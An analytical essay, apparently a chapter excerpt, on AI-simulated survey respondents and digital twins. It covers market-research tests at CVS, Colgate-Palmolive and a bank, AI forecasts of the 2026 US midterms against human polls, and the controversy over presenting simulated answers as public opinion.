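Bisbee and colleagues also found that the same prompt produced significantly different results over three months. That would be especially harmful in a tracking poll, which repeats the same question to see whether opinion has moved. If approval of the president fell from 44 to 40 percent after a company updated its model, a client could not tell whether the public or the software had changed. Keeping the old version of the model would prevent this, but it would lack information about new events unless someone added them to the prompt, and adding them made most answers worse in the THESEUS experiment.

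## Tests in market research

Simile's paying clients are mostly companies, including CVS, the consulting firm Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront, according to The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026). Replacing human respondents is more plausible for these companies than for pollsters, because a company often needs to know only which of several ideas people like best. Park told Sequoia Capital that clients often start with concept testing, in which people react to a proposed product or advertising message. He said clients now test five or ten ideas at most and are drawn to the prospect of testing 1,000.

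### CVS and its twins

Narasimhan, who runs customer insights at CVS, described the company's program in its 2026 white paper, *The Flight Simulator for Management*. The simulations draw on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 people in over 200 "behavioral scenarios". IT Brew's *How CVS Health is exploring digital twin technology* (2026) puts the number of digital twins at more than 100,000, and Narasimhan gave the same figure on Becker's Health IT podcast. The Next Web reported that CVS used 400,000 twins, probably confusing the number of twins with the number of participants.

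Narasimhan told IT Brew that the responses came from AI-moderated interviews. But there are only about seven responses per person on average, too few to describe anyone in detail. This is a further sign that they are the SocSci210 research data. The twins also rely on the short interviews, behavioral signals and spending data that Narasimhan mentioned on the podcast. Simile charges more for larger panels, so buyers have a reason to ask which number a vendor is quoting.

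In internal tests, CVS's simulations reproduced the company's existing findings with agreement rates of "up to 95%". That is the best result, and Narasimhan gave IT Brew a range of 85 to 95 percent. Simile claims 85 to 99 percent, depending on the group. CVS's venture capital arm has invested in Simile, so the company has a financial interest in the results.

What 85 percent means depends on the measure:

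- If it is normalized accuracy, as in the Stanford study, giving everyone the most common answer would already score about 75 percent.
- If it is 100 percent minus the total variation distance, a result of 85 percent is at the limit of what Park considers strong evidence, and allows a 15-point error on a yes-or-no question.
- If it is the share of earlier conclusions that the twins reproduced, they got three in 20 wrong.

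A buyer would also need to know which groups score 85 and which score 99. CVS especially values twins of people who are hard to reach, such as patients with weakened immune systems, but a high average is weak evidence that the twins of such a group are accurate.

### Known and unknown answers

Reproducing a known result is easier than predicting a new one, partly because the answer may already be in the system. CVS adjusts its agents using past survey responses and the results of earlier experiments, and for one project it combined about 50 past studies into them. If agents are tested on a study that was used to build them, agreement shows only that they retained the information. A stricter test would use a study left out of the agents, or record their predictions before anyone surveys real people.

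Past findings also include many that an experienced manager could have guessed. Suppose 90 of 100 findings were expected and 10 were surprising. Twins that reproduce 89 of the expected findings and 6 of the surprising ones score 95 percent, even though they miss 4 of the 10 results that justified the research. The score is informative only when compared with what an ordinary chatbot, or the manager, would have predicted.

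CVS Health does say that its simulations predicted the direction and relative size of new results before researchers collected the data. That is the right kind of evidence, but the company doesn't say how many predictions succeeded or failed. Its most interesting example is a study of why patients stop taking their medicine. Along with familiar reasons such as side effects, the twins' answers included anxiety about being able to get a refill. Narasimhan said on the podcast that CVS's operational data supported this.

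Events after the interviews make new questions even harder to answer. Narasimhan said CVS's twins read the news to stay current, with Democratic twins reading Democratic outlets and Republican twins reading Republican ones. In the THESEUS experiment, adding news made most answers worse, though those agents all received the same briefing. Using different outlets for each party avoids giving every twin the same news, but it could make each party's twins more alike than its voters are.

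CVS does not present the twins as a complete replacement for live studies. Its February 2026 announcement describes simulations as a way to decide what to test in the market (CVS Health, 2026), and the company's white paper keeps live studies as the final test for high-stakes choices. Fierce Healthcare's *A look at how CVS is leaning on 'agentic twins'* reports that the team may do further research with real consumers when a twin gives an unusual answer.

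### Colgate-Palmolive's product surveys

The consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs give much more detail about their methods in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025). The study used 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products, with 9,300 respondents in all. In each survey, 150 to 400 Americans looked at one idea and rated how likely they were to buy it, from 1 to 5.

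The researchers gave GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the respondents' demographic traits and showed the models the same product ideas. When GPT-4o had to reply with a number, it usually chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. So the researchers had each AI respondent write a short reaction instead and converted the text into a rating.

The conversion uses an embedding model, a program that represents the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers, so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. It compares the reaction with five reference sentences, one for each rating, ranging from very unlikely to very likely to buy. If $s_r$ is the similarity to the sentence for rating $r$, and $s_{\min}$ is the lowest of the five similarities, the probability of that rating is

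$$p_r=\frac{s_r-s_{\min}}{\sum_{k=1}^{5}(s_k-s_{\min})}$$

Suppose the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65. Subtracting 0.50 from each and dividing the results by their total gives probabilities of 0, 10, 20, 40 and 30 percent, for an average rating of 3.9. An enthusiastic but hesitant reaction therefore counts partly as a 4 and partly as a 5. The researchers repeated this with six sets of reference sentences and averaged the results.

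### What the 90 percent measures

Maier and colleagues report that this method achieved 90 percent of human test–retest reliability. They did not survey anyone twice. They randomly split each product's respondents into two halves, calculated the average rating in each half, and measured how well the two sets of 57 averages correlated. They also correlated the AI averages with those of one human half. After 2,000 random splits, they calculated

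$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{average correlation between the AI and one human half}}{\text{average correlation between the two human halves}}$$

Correlations of 0.63 and 0.70, for example, would give a score of 90 percent.

The division makes some sense because the products' average ratings clustered around 4.0, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.2 points, so two groups of people would rank the products somewhat differently by chance. But the score can exceed 100 percent, like the normalized accuracy in the Stanford study. If the two human halves correlate at 0.64, a prediction that matches every product's true average will correlate at 0.80 with either half, because it has no sampling error of its own. Its score would be 125 percent, so a score of 90 percent is more than 10 points short of perfect.

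Without the division, the correlation between GPT-4o's averages and those of the full human samples was 0.72. If the averages follow a bell curve, the chance that the AI and the human panel put two randomly chosen products in the same order is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin(0.72)}{\pi}\approx 0.76$$

They would agree about three times in four, compared with half the time for a coin toss. In some of the disagreements, the human panel would be wrong.

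None of these figures measures purchases. The products were hypothetical, and respondents risked no money by saying they would buy. The AI respondents rated weak products lower than people did. Maier and colleagues consider this a possible advantage because people tend to be too positive in such surveys. Only sales data could show whether the lower ratings were more accurate.

The study does provide good evidence that the models used the product descriptions. The researchers trained a conventional prediction program on the human results from half of the surveys, giving it demographics and basic product facts such as category and price level. The program scored 65 percent on the other half, compared with 88 percent for the AI respondents. However, the researchers had adjusted the reference sentences by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on others. They think the method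 worked because people discuss such products so much online, and they don't expect it to work for products that are scarce in the model's training data.

Their other experiments are even more useful for comparing product tests with polls, because the most accurate ranking and the most accurate distribution of answers came from different methods. In the table, a distribution score of 1 means the AI and human answers had the same distribution. All four methods showed the model a picture of the product idea.

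| Method | Ranking score (%) | Distribution score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with demographics, number only | 82 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o with demographics, written reaction | 90 | 0.88 |
| Gemini with demographics, written reaction | 91 | 0.80 |
| Gemini without demographics, written reaction | 16 | 0.91 |

Without demographics, Gemini responded about as favorably to one product as to another in nearly every case. This resembled the human results, in which nearly every product averaged about 4, but was almost useless for choosing among the products. With the best single set of reference sentences, the ranking score was 50 percent. GPT-4o's plain numbers, by contrast, averaged about 3.0 when people's averaged 4.0, but ranked the products fairly well.

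The distribution score is 1 minus the largest gap between the shares of human and AI respondents who answer at or below any given point on the scale. If 30 percent of people but 42 percent of AI respondents give a rating of 3 or lower, and no other gap is larger, the score is 0.88. The method that scored 90 percent for ranking still had an average largest gap of 12 points, which would be a serious error in a poll.

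### Purchases by bank customers

Companies have an advantage over pollsters because they can often observe what people do. Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked Park why a company shouldn't just run 1,000 Facebook ads and count the clicks. He replied that only certain people respond to online experiments, and that a simulation can test more ideas on any population. He also acknowledged a gap between what people say and what they do.

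Researchers at the consultancy Oliver Wyman and Columbia Business School tested twins against real behavior in a September 2026 working paper. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes two experiments with about 330,000 customers in total. The bank used twins built from account and spending data to help choose how to present an offer to each customer. Compared with the bank's usual messages, credit card sign-ups rose by 6 percent and payroll transfers by 25 percent.

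These increases are relative, so if 2 percent of customers normally accepted each offer, the new rates would be 2.12 and 2.5 percent. The credit card result was only marginally significant, and customers in the twin group also received more varied messages, which may explain some or all of the difference. Oliver Wyman funded the research and employs the first 12 authors. Still, the bank could count how many customers accepted, so it did not have to trust the twins' answers.

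### Consistent answers that differ from people's

Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr tested whether AI samples give the same results when a study is repeated, and whether those results match people's. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a post on their research center's blog, CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, summarizes the study. The researchers ran a survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with three human samples from Prolific and 21 AI datasets from ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen, a Chinese model. The data covered 123 variables and 11,648 observations.

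The study compared three ways of creating AI respondents. Samples requested as a whole batch passed 59 percent of the checks for consistency between waves. Building the sample one step at a time raised this to 75 percent. The third method, which created a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, reached 86 percent, almost the same as the 87 percent for the human samples.

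Agreement with the human samples improved much less, and averaged below 0.50 on the study's scale in nearly all the AI conditions. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable from wave to wave. Product opinions and the relationships between answers were less stable, and a company choosing how to market a vegetarian burger would need those results.

This study is not a direct test of Simile, because it used general chatbots rather than twins of interviewed people and took its human benchmark from an online panel. It does show why a buyer should ask what a reliability figure compares, since the 86 percent here compares AI answers with other AI answers, while the Colgate study's 90 percent compares them with people's.

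The result is also relevant to the confidence scores that CVS attaches to its simulations. The company calculates them from several factors, including the model's own probabilities and its past performance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every week may assign that answer a high probability. Past performance is a better guide to accuracy if the new question resembles the old ones.

### Ranking options and estimating a share

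A product test often only has to rank the options, and the ranking can be right even when the percentages are too inaccurate for a poll. Suppose 40, 30 and 20 percent of shoppers would buy three new shampoos, but the twins' answers give 55, 45 and 35 percent. The order is the same, so the company will still choose the right shampoo. A poll with the same errors would be 15 points off on every question and would show a majority where none exists.

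*Can AI predict what customers will buy* (Popular AI, 2026) reports a similar contrast in a study by the Nürnberg Institute for Market Decisions. AI consumers' brand choices matched real consumers' about 79 percent of the time, but the AI consumers' attitudes toward the brands were overly positive.

The ranking is reliable only if the errors are similar for all the options and the options are far enough apart. Adobe's twins largely missed the opposition to one of the company's four proposed tools, and an error like that can move a bad idea up the ranking. In an election where the leader has 51 percent and the opponent 49, underestimating the leader by just over a point puts the wrong candidate first.

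Companies can limit the harm from mistakes by using twins only for the first round. If twins narrow 50 ideas to five and a human survey then tests those five, a bad idea among them leads to one unnecessary test. Rejecting a good idea does more lasting harm, because nobody tests it again and the mistake goes unnoticed. The company can estimate how often this happens by including a few rejected ideas in the human survey. Sarstedt (2024), in *Using large language models to generate silicon samples*, also sees the most promise for AI samples in the early stages of research. A published poll usually has no second round, and readers take its percentages as the result.

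AI respondents are better suited to ranking options than to estimating what share of people will choose each one. A political campaign choosing between two slogans may need only a ranking. But a manufacturer deciding how many bottles of the winning shampoo to produce needs to know how many people will buy it, and an error of 15 points could leave it with a lot of unsold stock.

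## The 2026 midterm elections as a test

Most of the tests described so far compared AI answers with a survey of people. Such a survey has its own errors, and the model's training data may have included its results or those of similar surveys. An election avoids both problems, because officials count the votes and the result cannot be in the training data of a model trained before election day. The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which voters chose the whole House of Representatives and 35 senators, were therefore a rare chance to compare AI respondents and human polls fairly.

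An election is also an easy test, because party loyalty settles most votes in advance, so AI respondents that forecast it badly would have failed under favorable conditions. And it tests only forecasting. *AI polls are fake polls*, published on the statistician Nate Silver's website, argues that the main purpose of a poll is to gather new data on what people think. AI respondents that forecast an election well could still be wrong about public opinion on health care or housing.

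### Verasight's Senate forecasts

Verasight published its test on 18 November. Morris, Leff and Enns, who had built THESEUS earlier in the year, extended the method from the country as a whole to individual states and applied it to 14 competitive Senate races.

They started with a table of 21 million cells, each estimating how many people had a particular combination of traits. They adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew Research Center's 2026 figures on party identification, then drew 1,000 personas for each state. They had GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, estimate the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day, so neither reflected the last weeks of the campaign.

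The study measures errors in the margin, which is the Democrat's lead over the Republican, counting only those two candidates. A 3-point error in each candidate's share therefore produces a 6-point error in the margin.

| | AI forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean toward Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Error left after removing the lean (points) | 6.0 | 5.1 |
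| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row follows from the two above it:

$$\text{remaining error}=\sqrt{\text{total error}^2-\text{lean}^2}$$

It measures how well each method distinguished one state from another, apart from its general tilt. The AI forecasts tilted more and distinguished states less well, and the stronger tilt accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in squared error.

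### How much 14 races can show

The polls did slightly better than the AI forecasts, correctly predicting one more winner. Coin tosses would correctly predict nine or more of the 14 races about one time in five. If the errors were independent, one method's squared error would have to be about two and a half times the other's for chance to be an unlikely explanation, but the ratio here was 1.7. A race-by-race comparison would be more sensitive because the same surprises affected both methods.

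The errors were not independent, because all 14 elections took place on the same day and Democrats did better than expected in most of the country. The 5.7-point lean is therefore closer to one observation about 2026 than to 14. The same method might lean the other way in another year, or hardly at all.

The table suggests that the Democrats' strong year was not the only reason the AI forecasts were less accurate than the polls. If the Republican had done 5.7 points better in every race, the AI forecasts' lean would have disappeared and their error would have fallen to 6.0 points, but the polls' error would have fallen to 5.5. The AI forecasts would have been more accurate than the polls only if Republicans had done more than 7 points better in every race.

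The study used the New York Times's returns as of 5 November, when states were still counting. Late votes could change both methods' error figures, but they would shift both average leans by the same amount, so the AI forecasts would still be 1.9 points more Republican than the polls.

The AI forecasts also depended on people's answers. The balance between the parties came from Pew's surveys, and the balance of past votes came from the 2024 results, so GPT-6 Sol did not have to estimate how Democratic or Republican each state was. The test therefore doesn't show how well a model would forecast with no human data.

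It also doesn't show how Simile's twins would do. A twin built from a September interview could have included whether the person intended to vote, and for whom. That might have made the twin more accurate, but it would also have made the exercise more like a poll.

The researchers also had the personas answer several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey that had not yet published its results. When it does, the comparison will test both opinions and votes, again using answers the model could not have had access to.

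### The voters the model misjudged

Verasight also compared the personas with the CNN Voter Poll, a survey of people who voted in the election. The personas' differences between groups mostly went in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79, but they were too small. A correlation doesn't measure whether differences are the right size. If Democrats really led by 40 points in one group, 20 in another and 0 in a third, simulated leads of 20, 10 and 0 would correlate perfectly with the real ones.

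Smith found the opposite fault in Pew's digital twins. THESEUS understated party differences, probably because party, ideology and past vote were assigned separately. The new result complicates that explanation, because assigning those traits separately should not shrink differences by age or race. The Senate personas' errors therefore probably have another cause too, possibly in the model itself.

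The largest errors concerned young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. These groups have weak party ties or short voting records, and Argyle and colleagues had also found independents the hardest to predict. In the Voter Poll, 2024 non-voters who turned out in 2026 favored Democrats for the House by 71 to 25 percent. If they made up a tenth of the electorate and a model split them evenly, that error alone would cut the Democrats' predicted lead by 4.6 points.

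The benchmark is not fully independent of the study, because Verasight describes itself as a primary data contributor to the Voter Poll. That doesn't affect the main result, which is based on counted votes.

### How accurate the human polls were

Human polls were also inaccurate in 2026. In *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, published by Axios the day after the election, Rothschild (2026) reported that Democrats were on course to win the national House vote by about 13 points, while the final Silver Bulletin polling average had them ahead by 8.9. That 4-point miss was larger than the average errors of 2016 and 2024 and similar to that of 2020.

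Morris ranks the year slightly lower. He combined the national House vote with individual races for the Senate, the House and governor, and found that Democrats beat their polls by an average of 3.5 points. The typical miss since 1998, in either direction, is 2.8 points. By his count, the 2026 miss was the fourth-largest in that period, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. The error was almost 10 points in Georgia's Senate race and about 9 in Texas and North Carolina.

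Pollsters differed widely in accuracy. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026), written for Newsweek, ranked five of them by their final polls in the six Senate races that the Cook Political Report had rated as toss-ups. Democrats won all six. The last column, calculated from the individual errors Stevenson lists, uses the same measure as Verasight's study.

| Pollster | Races polled | Average error in the margin | Root-mean-square error |
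|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | 6 | 2.10 | 2.8 |
| AtlasIntel | 6 | 2.42 | 3.1 |
| YouGov | 5 | 3.98 | 4.6 |
| InsiderAdvantage | 4 | 4.88 | 5.0 |
| Emerson | 4 | 7.15 | 7.15 or more |

New York Times/Siena had some luck, because it interviewed only about 700 likely voters in most of these states, and sampling error alone would typically put the lead off by 3.6 points with samples that small. InsiderAdvantage's score leaves out Texas, where each of the three pollsters above it had its largest miss.

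These figures aren't directly comparable with the AI forecasts' 8.3 points, because most of the polls date from the last days of the campaign and cover fewer races. But they do show what a client could have bought by waiting. The AI forecasts might also have improved by November, but information about late changes could have reached the personas only through the news or other people's polls.

### Why the polls missed

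Pollsters have to estimate both whom people support and which of them will vote. In an October article for Pew, *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, Dimock (2026) warned that turnout would be harder to estimate. Dimock argued that surveys capture preferences fairly well, but that people are bad at predicting their own behavior, and that low-turnout elections such as midterms make this worse.

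Morris thinks turnout explains most of the miss. He weighted his own polls of all adults to match Trump's 1.5-point win over Kamala Harris in 2024, counting only votes for those two. Among people who said they would definitely vote in 2026, however, Harris had won by 5.2 points, close to the Voter Poll's figure of about 5 for those who did vote. These definite voters favored Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, and the result was heading for about 14. He believes pollsters reached the right people but used likely-voter models that gave too much weight to whether someone had voted before.

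Morris also checked whether the polls had found enough people who changed sides. In his final poll, 9 percent of the Trump voters who were certain to vote backed Democrats, compared with 7 percent in the Voter Poll. This is good evidence that his sample was sound, though he has an interest in finding that it was, and Verasight supplied data to both sides of the comparison. He concedes that his checks could have missed some non-response.

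The weighting may have contributed. *Total Recall Bias*, a study by Nuttycombe and Foley that had Morris on its polling committee, found that some people who voted for Trump in 2024 no longer admitted it. Suppose 100 people voted, 50 for each candidate, and one Trump voter now plans to vote Democratic and claims to have chosen Harris. If nobody else has switched, Democrats lead by 51 to 49. But the pollster sees 51 Harris voters and 49 Trump voters, weights them to match the 50 to 50 result, and reports a tie. Nuttycombe and Foley estimate that this effect understated Democrats by 1 to 2 points in a typical national poll, so turnout could explain the rest.

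Verasight's personas may have had a similar problem. Their creators calibrated them to the 2024 result, but a different mix of people voted in 2026. If the method did not shift its simulated electorate far enough toward Harris voters, its forecasts would lean Republican, as the polls did.

### AI personas that leaned toward Democrats

Academic forecasters also underestimated Democrats in the Senate. In October, *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott, 2026) summarized 17 studies prepared for a special issue of the journal *PS: Political Science & Politics*. All 12 House forecasts predicted a Democratic win. Most contributors expected Republicans to win the Senate narrowly, but Democrats won 56 of the 100 seats.

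In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) polled AI personas, drawing on research into how people answer survey questions. They gave each persona a biography, memories of important events and, in some cases, news to read, then had it decide in stages whether to vote and for whom. They estimated the result in every House district from one week of simulated answers, using a statistical model that predicts how each type of person will vote and adds up the predictions, weighted by how many such people live in the district.

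Jonaitis and colleagues' personas put Democrats 18.7 points ahead nationally, when the polling average had them ahead by 8.7. The researchers describe this as a persistent leftward bias. Personas with only demographics had favored Democrats less than the polls did, and adding more detail raised the estimate to 10 points above the polling average. Personas that read the news favored Democrats more than those that did not, though the difference was very uncertain.

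The actual result was about 14 points, almost halfway between the two estimates. The simulation was therefore about as accurate a forecast as the polling average, with an error of about 5 points in the opposite direction. But it was meant to reproduce what people were telling pollsters, and it missed that by 10 points. A single national figure can also be close to the result by chance, and Jonaitis and colleagues do not claim to have shown that their method predicts accurately.

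Verasight's personas leaned 5.7 points toward Republicans in Senate races, while these leaned about 5 points toward Democrats in the House vote. The contests differ, but a buyer comparing these two carefully built systems would not even have known in which direction to correct their results.

The choice of model can matter just as much. *Simulating the Makerfield by-election with LLMs*, an informal test posted hours before the result of the June 2026 British by-election, gave several models identical prompts. GPT-5.4 mini correctly predicted that Labour's Andy Burnham would win, and by roughly the right number of votes. Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek predicted a landslide for the Reform party. The simulation also gave almost no votes to Restore Britain, a party founded that February, which came third in the actual vote.

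### Aaru's record

Neither Simile nor Aaru, the startup that Morris named in his 2025 article, appears to have published a forecast of the 2026 midterms. Aaru did forecast the 2024 presidential election. According to Semafor's *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (2024), it created at least 1,000 AI voters in each key state, gave each one hundreds of traits, and, until two days before the vote, fed them the news such a person might follow.

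Aaru gave Trump a 73 percent chance of winning Arizona and a 62 percent chance in both North Carolina and Georgia. It gave Harris a 63 percent chance in Michigan and made her a very slight favorite in Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Trump won all seven states. A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better. Aaru scored 0.23, compared with the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50 percent for every state.

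Cameron Fink, one of the founders, replied that "a coin flip is a coin flip" and that the forecast was within the margin of error, according to Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024). He had a point, since conventional forecasts were also close to even. But a forecast so near 50 percent can't count as a success either, and it doesn't support his claim that AI polling was "still more accurate" than traditional polling.

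Aaru has since reported a much better result. Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*, writes that Aaru's simulation of New York's mayoral primary came within 2,000 votes of the final count. More than a million people voted, so that is a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point. Even an excellent method would probably need luck to come that close. To judge the result, a client would need to see the forecast Aaru made before the vote and its forecasts of other races.

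### Whether the polls' miss helps the case for AI

After the 2024 election, Reed Albergotti of Semafor argued that anyone paying for polls that get the result wrong "might as well use AI and save money". This argument works only if the AI forecasts are about as accurate as the polls. In 2026 the polls erred, but Verasight's AI forecasts erred further in the same direction, so replacing the polls with them would have made the error larger.

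Aaru argues for simulation on different grounds, saying that people misreport what they will do. Ned Koh, another founder, told Roytburg about a survey by the consultancy EY in which 82 percent of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. He said the real figure is 20 to 30 percent, and that Aaru's simulation produced a figure of about 40 percent. This is a serious objection to surveys, and voting is a well-known example, because people tend to overstate how likely they are to vote.

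In 2026, however, the people who told Morris's interviewers that they would definitely vote closely resembled those who did. Many pollsters discarded that information when they applied their turnout models. A better poll would have made more use of what people said about their plans to vote, and AI respondents have no such plans to report. This is partly hindsight, since taking people at their word could fail in another year, but it suggests fixing the turnout models before giving up the interviews.

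AI forecasts may be more useful where there are few polls. Dimock notes that the rising cost of good polling has left some states and localities without reliable data, and a campaign there might accept an 8-point error if the forecast cost only a few dollars. It would still need to know whether the personas did better than a much simpler forecast, such as the district's last result adjusted for the national swing, which is itself estimated from polls.

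An informal experiment by a newsletter writer shows how much a model's forecast can depend on polls. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) gave ten chatbots information from polls, betting markets and his own forecasting model, and had them predict the elections two weeks beforehand. All ten correctly predicted that Democrats would win both the House and the Senate. When he removed the polls, six of the ten predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate.

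## Whether AI answers presented as public opinion betray the public

Morris made the charge of betrayal in September 2025, about products that startups sold as "AI polls". In March 2026, AI answers appeared in the news as the views of the American public.

### Two cases in March 2026

On 19 March, the news site Axios interviewed Olivia Walton, who founded a maternal health center at Heartland Forward, an Arkansas nonprofit. Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) cited new findings by Aaru that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. Aaru had used AI agents to produce the findings and had not asked any people. Readers learned this only after Axios changed the story to describe Aaru as an AI simulation firm and added an editor's note explaining the change.

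Heartland Forward had disclosed the simulation, but in a place that was easy to miss. Its release, *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), presents the results as the views of "Americans" and "respondents". Only a note at the end explains that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals. The same note claims that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to bias.

According to the release, nearly 60 percent of respondents reported that they or someone close to them had experienced complications during pregnancy or childbirth. An AI agent has no pregnancies or relatives to report on, so this figure is a model's guess about how common such experiences are. Verasight's AI respondents made their largest errors on health care. Axios reported a majority, but only 52.6 percent of the simulated respondents trusted physicians and 52.1 percent trusted nurses, so an error of 3 points could account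 for both majorities.

On 31 March, a second story, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026), repeated the nonprofit's claim that 88 percent of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious issue, without mentioning Aaru or AI.

The Public Sentiment Institute, a small polling firm, was more open about a poll it published the same month, disclosing in its methodology statement that it had combined 373 real respondents with 114 AI agents. The agents made up 23 percent of the total, so if their answers were 10 points off, they would have moved the overall result by 2.3 points. Including them also made the poll look more precise than it was, because the usual formula gives a margin of error of 4.4 points for 487 respondents but 5.1 points for the 373 real ones.

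In response, Morris announced on his polling-average site, 50+1 (also called FiftyPlusOne), that it would not use either kind of result. Nate Silver's site, Silver Bulletin, called Aaru's implied claim to be free from bias "frankly preposterous". It also reported that Ben Warner, a co-founder of Electric Twin, did not find the Public Sentiment Institute's method particularly defensible, although his own company sells AI respondents. In April, the New York Times published *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, an essay on the Axios case by Recht and Leif Weatherby, who directs a research group called the Digital Theory Lab. They wrote that the findings "were made up".

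"Betrayal" covers several complaints, and better models would resolve only some of them. To see which, suppose that a simulation always produced the same percentages as a perfect survey.

### Misleading the reader

Someone who reads that 88 percent of Americans hold a view will assume that somebody asked a sample of Americans. If nobody did, the reader has a false belief about the evidence, even if the number is right. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, an article for the trade publication Campaigns & Elections, Allen Porter (2026) imagines a campaign manager who asks an AI model what undecided voters thought of last night's debate. He writes that the answer may well be correct, but that "no voter actually gave it".

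Honest labeling would remove the deception. People don't feel betrayed by a weather forecast, because they know it is a prediction. Joseph Wright, co-founder of the simulation startup Semilattice, makes this comparison in Key (2026), *It's kind of like magic*, a New Statesman article. He hopes simulated opinion will become as normal as the forecast once it has proved accurate often enough. He also thinks the label "synthetic" is unfair because it suggests the results are fake.

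This reply is sound if the label reaches the reader. In the Axios case, the label in the nonprofit's release did not make it into the first news story. Journalists shorten what they report, and a note on the last page is among the first things they cut. A label is more likely to survive if it is part of the finding, as in "88 percent of simulated Americans". That wording would also have made the result much less newsworthy, so an organization that wants coverage has a reason to avoid it.

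### Taking away people's voice

The second complaint is on behalf of the people whose opinions the simulation is supposed to report. In Pew Research Center's May 2026 Q&A, Courtney Kennedy argued that polls give the public a voice by letting leaders know what hardships people face and what they want the government to do differently. Morris made a similar argument on 50+1, citing the political scientist Sidney Verba's view that polls give everyone an equal chance to take part in democracy.

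Part of this argument is that people can tell a pollster something nobody expected. Natalie Jackson of the research firm GQR gave Silver Bulletin the example of voters in Arizona and Nevada who in 2024 voted for both Trump and wider abortion rights. A model that ties opinions too closely to party, as several of the tested systems did, would have trouble simulating such voters. The Democratic pollster John Hagner objected that using AI respondents means "asking the machine to tell you what you already believe".

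The Public Sentiment Institute later provided an example of what can go wrong, and it did so with real respondents. It was polling Florida's 2026 primary for governor, and its data showed Jay Collins with support in the twenties. The firm found this implausible. It picked out Collins supporters whose profiles seemed to fit a rival's coalition and counted them as leaning toward another candidate, James Fishback. Collins finished in the mid-20s and Fishback got 10 percent, according to Strength In Numbers. The respondents had been right, and the firm had replaced their answers with what it expected people like them to say. An AI respondent makes that replacement from the start, so there is no original answer to go back to. (The firm may also have had another motive. Fishback's campaign had paid it $1,575 in June, which it did not disclose. FiftyPlusOne banned it permanently in August.)

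A perfectly accurate simulation would include the surprises, so the argument about information would no longer apply. The claim that people are entitled to be asked would remain. Kennedy calls this a core philosophical point of polling. Asimov makes the same point about elections in his story, since Multivac's rule would be disturbing even if Multivac predicted every vote correctly.

But nobody has a right to take part in a poll, as citizens do in an election. A survey of 1,000 American adults reaches about one in 270,000, so replacing it with a simulation takes almost nothing away from any one person. The loss is collective, because leaders would no longer hear answers they had not predicted from people outside their own circle. That matters much more for a question about health policy than for one about a new shampoo, because customers who dislike the shampoo can refuse to buy it.

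#### Pollsters already model people they do not reach

Supporters of AI respondents can answer that most people don't speak in polls either, since weighting makes the few who respond stand in for everyone else. The result can badly misrepresent voters. Morris (2026) recalls in *All polls are models now* that Francesca Hong led the final polling average in a Wisconsin primary by 20 points and lost by about 1. In Minnesota's Democratic primary for senator, the last KSTP/SurveyUSA poll put Angie Craig 2 points ahead, but she lost by 19.6.

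Critics reply that weighting changes how much each person's answer counts, while a simulation has no answers from people to count. If a poll gives one young man a weight of five and he changes his mind, the result shifts as if five people had changed theirs. Both sites also exclude some results produced without AI. Silver Bulletin leaves out estimates from MRP, which predicts opinion in each state or district from demographics, and 50+1 leaves out purely model-based predictions. So they object to results without new answers from people, whatever software produced them.

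#### Groups that surveys rarely reach

Another reply is that a simulation could at least represent people who almost never answer surveys. Gallup researchers Marlar and Ritter list hard-to-reach populations among the possible uses of their agents.

This would be a strong argument if the simulations were accurate for those groups, but they tend to be least accurate where they are most needed. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, examined the issue in May 2026. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) suspect that synthetic responses are less accurate for groups that cost more to reach. This makes sense because a group that rarely answers surveys has also left less data for a model to learn from.

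For example, Heartland Forward's release reported that 51.1 percent of Black respondents were extremely concerned about maternal mortality, compared with 28.8 percent of white respondents. The gap may be real, since maternal deaths are more common among Black women. But Smith found that Pew's digital twins were especially error-prone for Black adults, and readers can't tell how much of the 22-point gap came from the model.

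Silver uses the example of young Black men who voted for Trump. A model can reasonably estimate what they think, but if their opinions shift, only someone who talks to them will find out. He concludes that cheap AI estimates make original interviews more valuable, and that a campaign should spend more on finding such voters because its competitors won't have the data.

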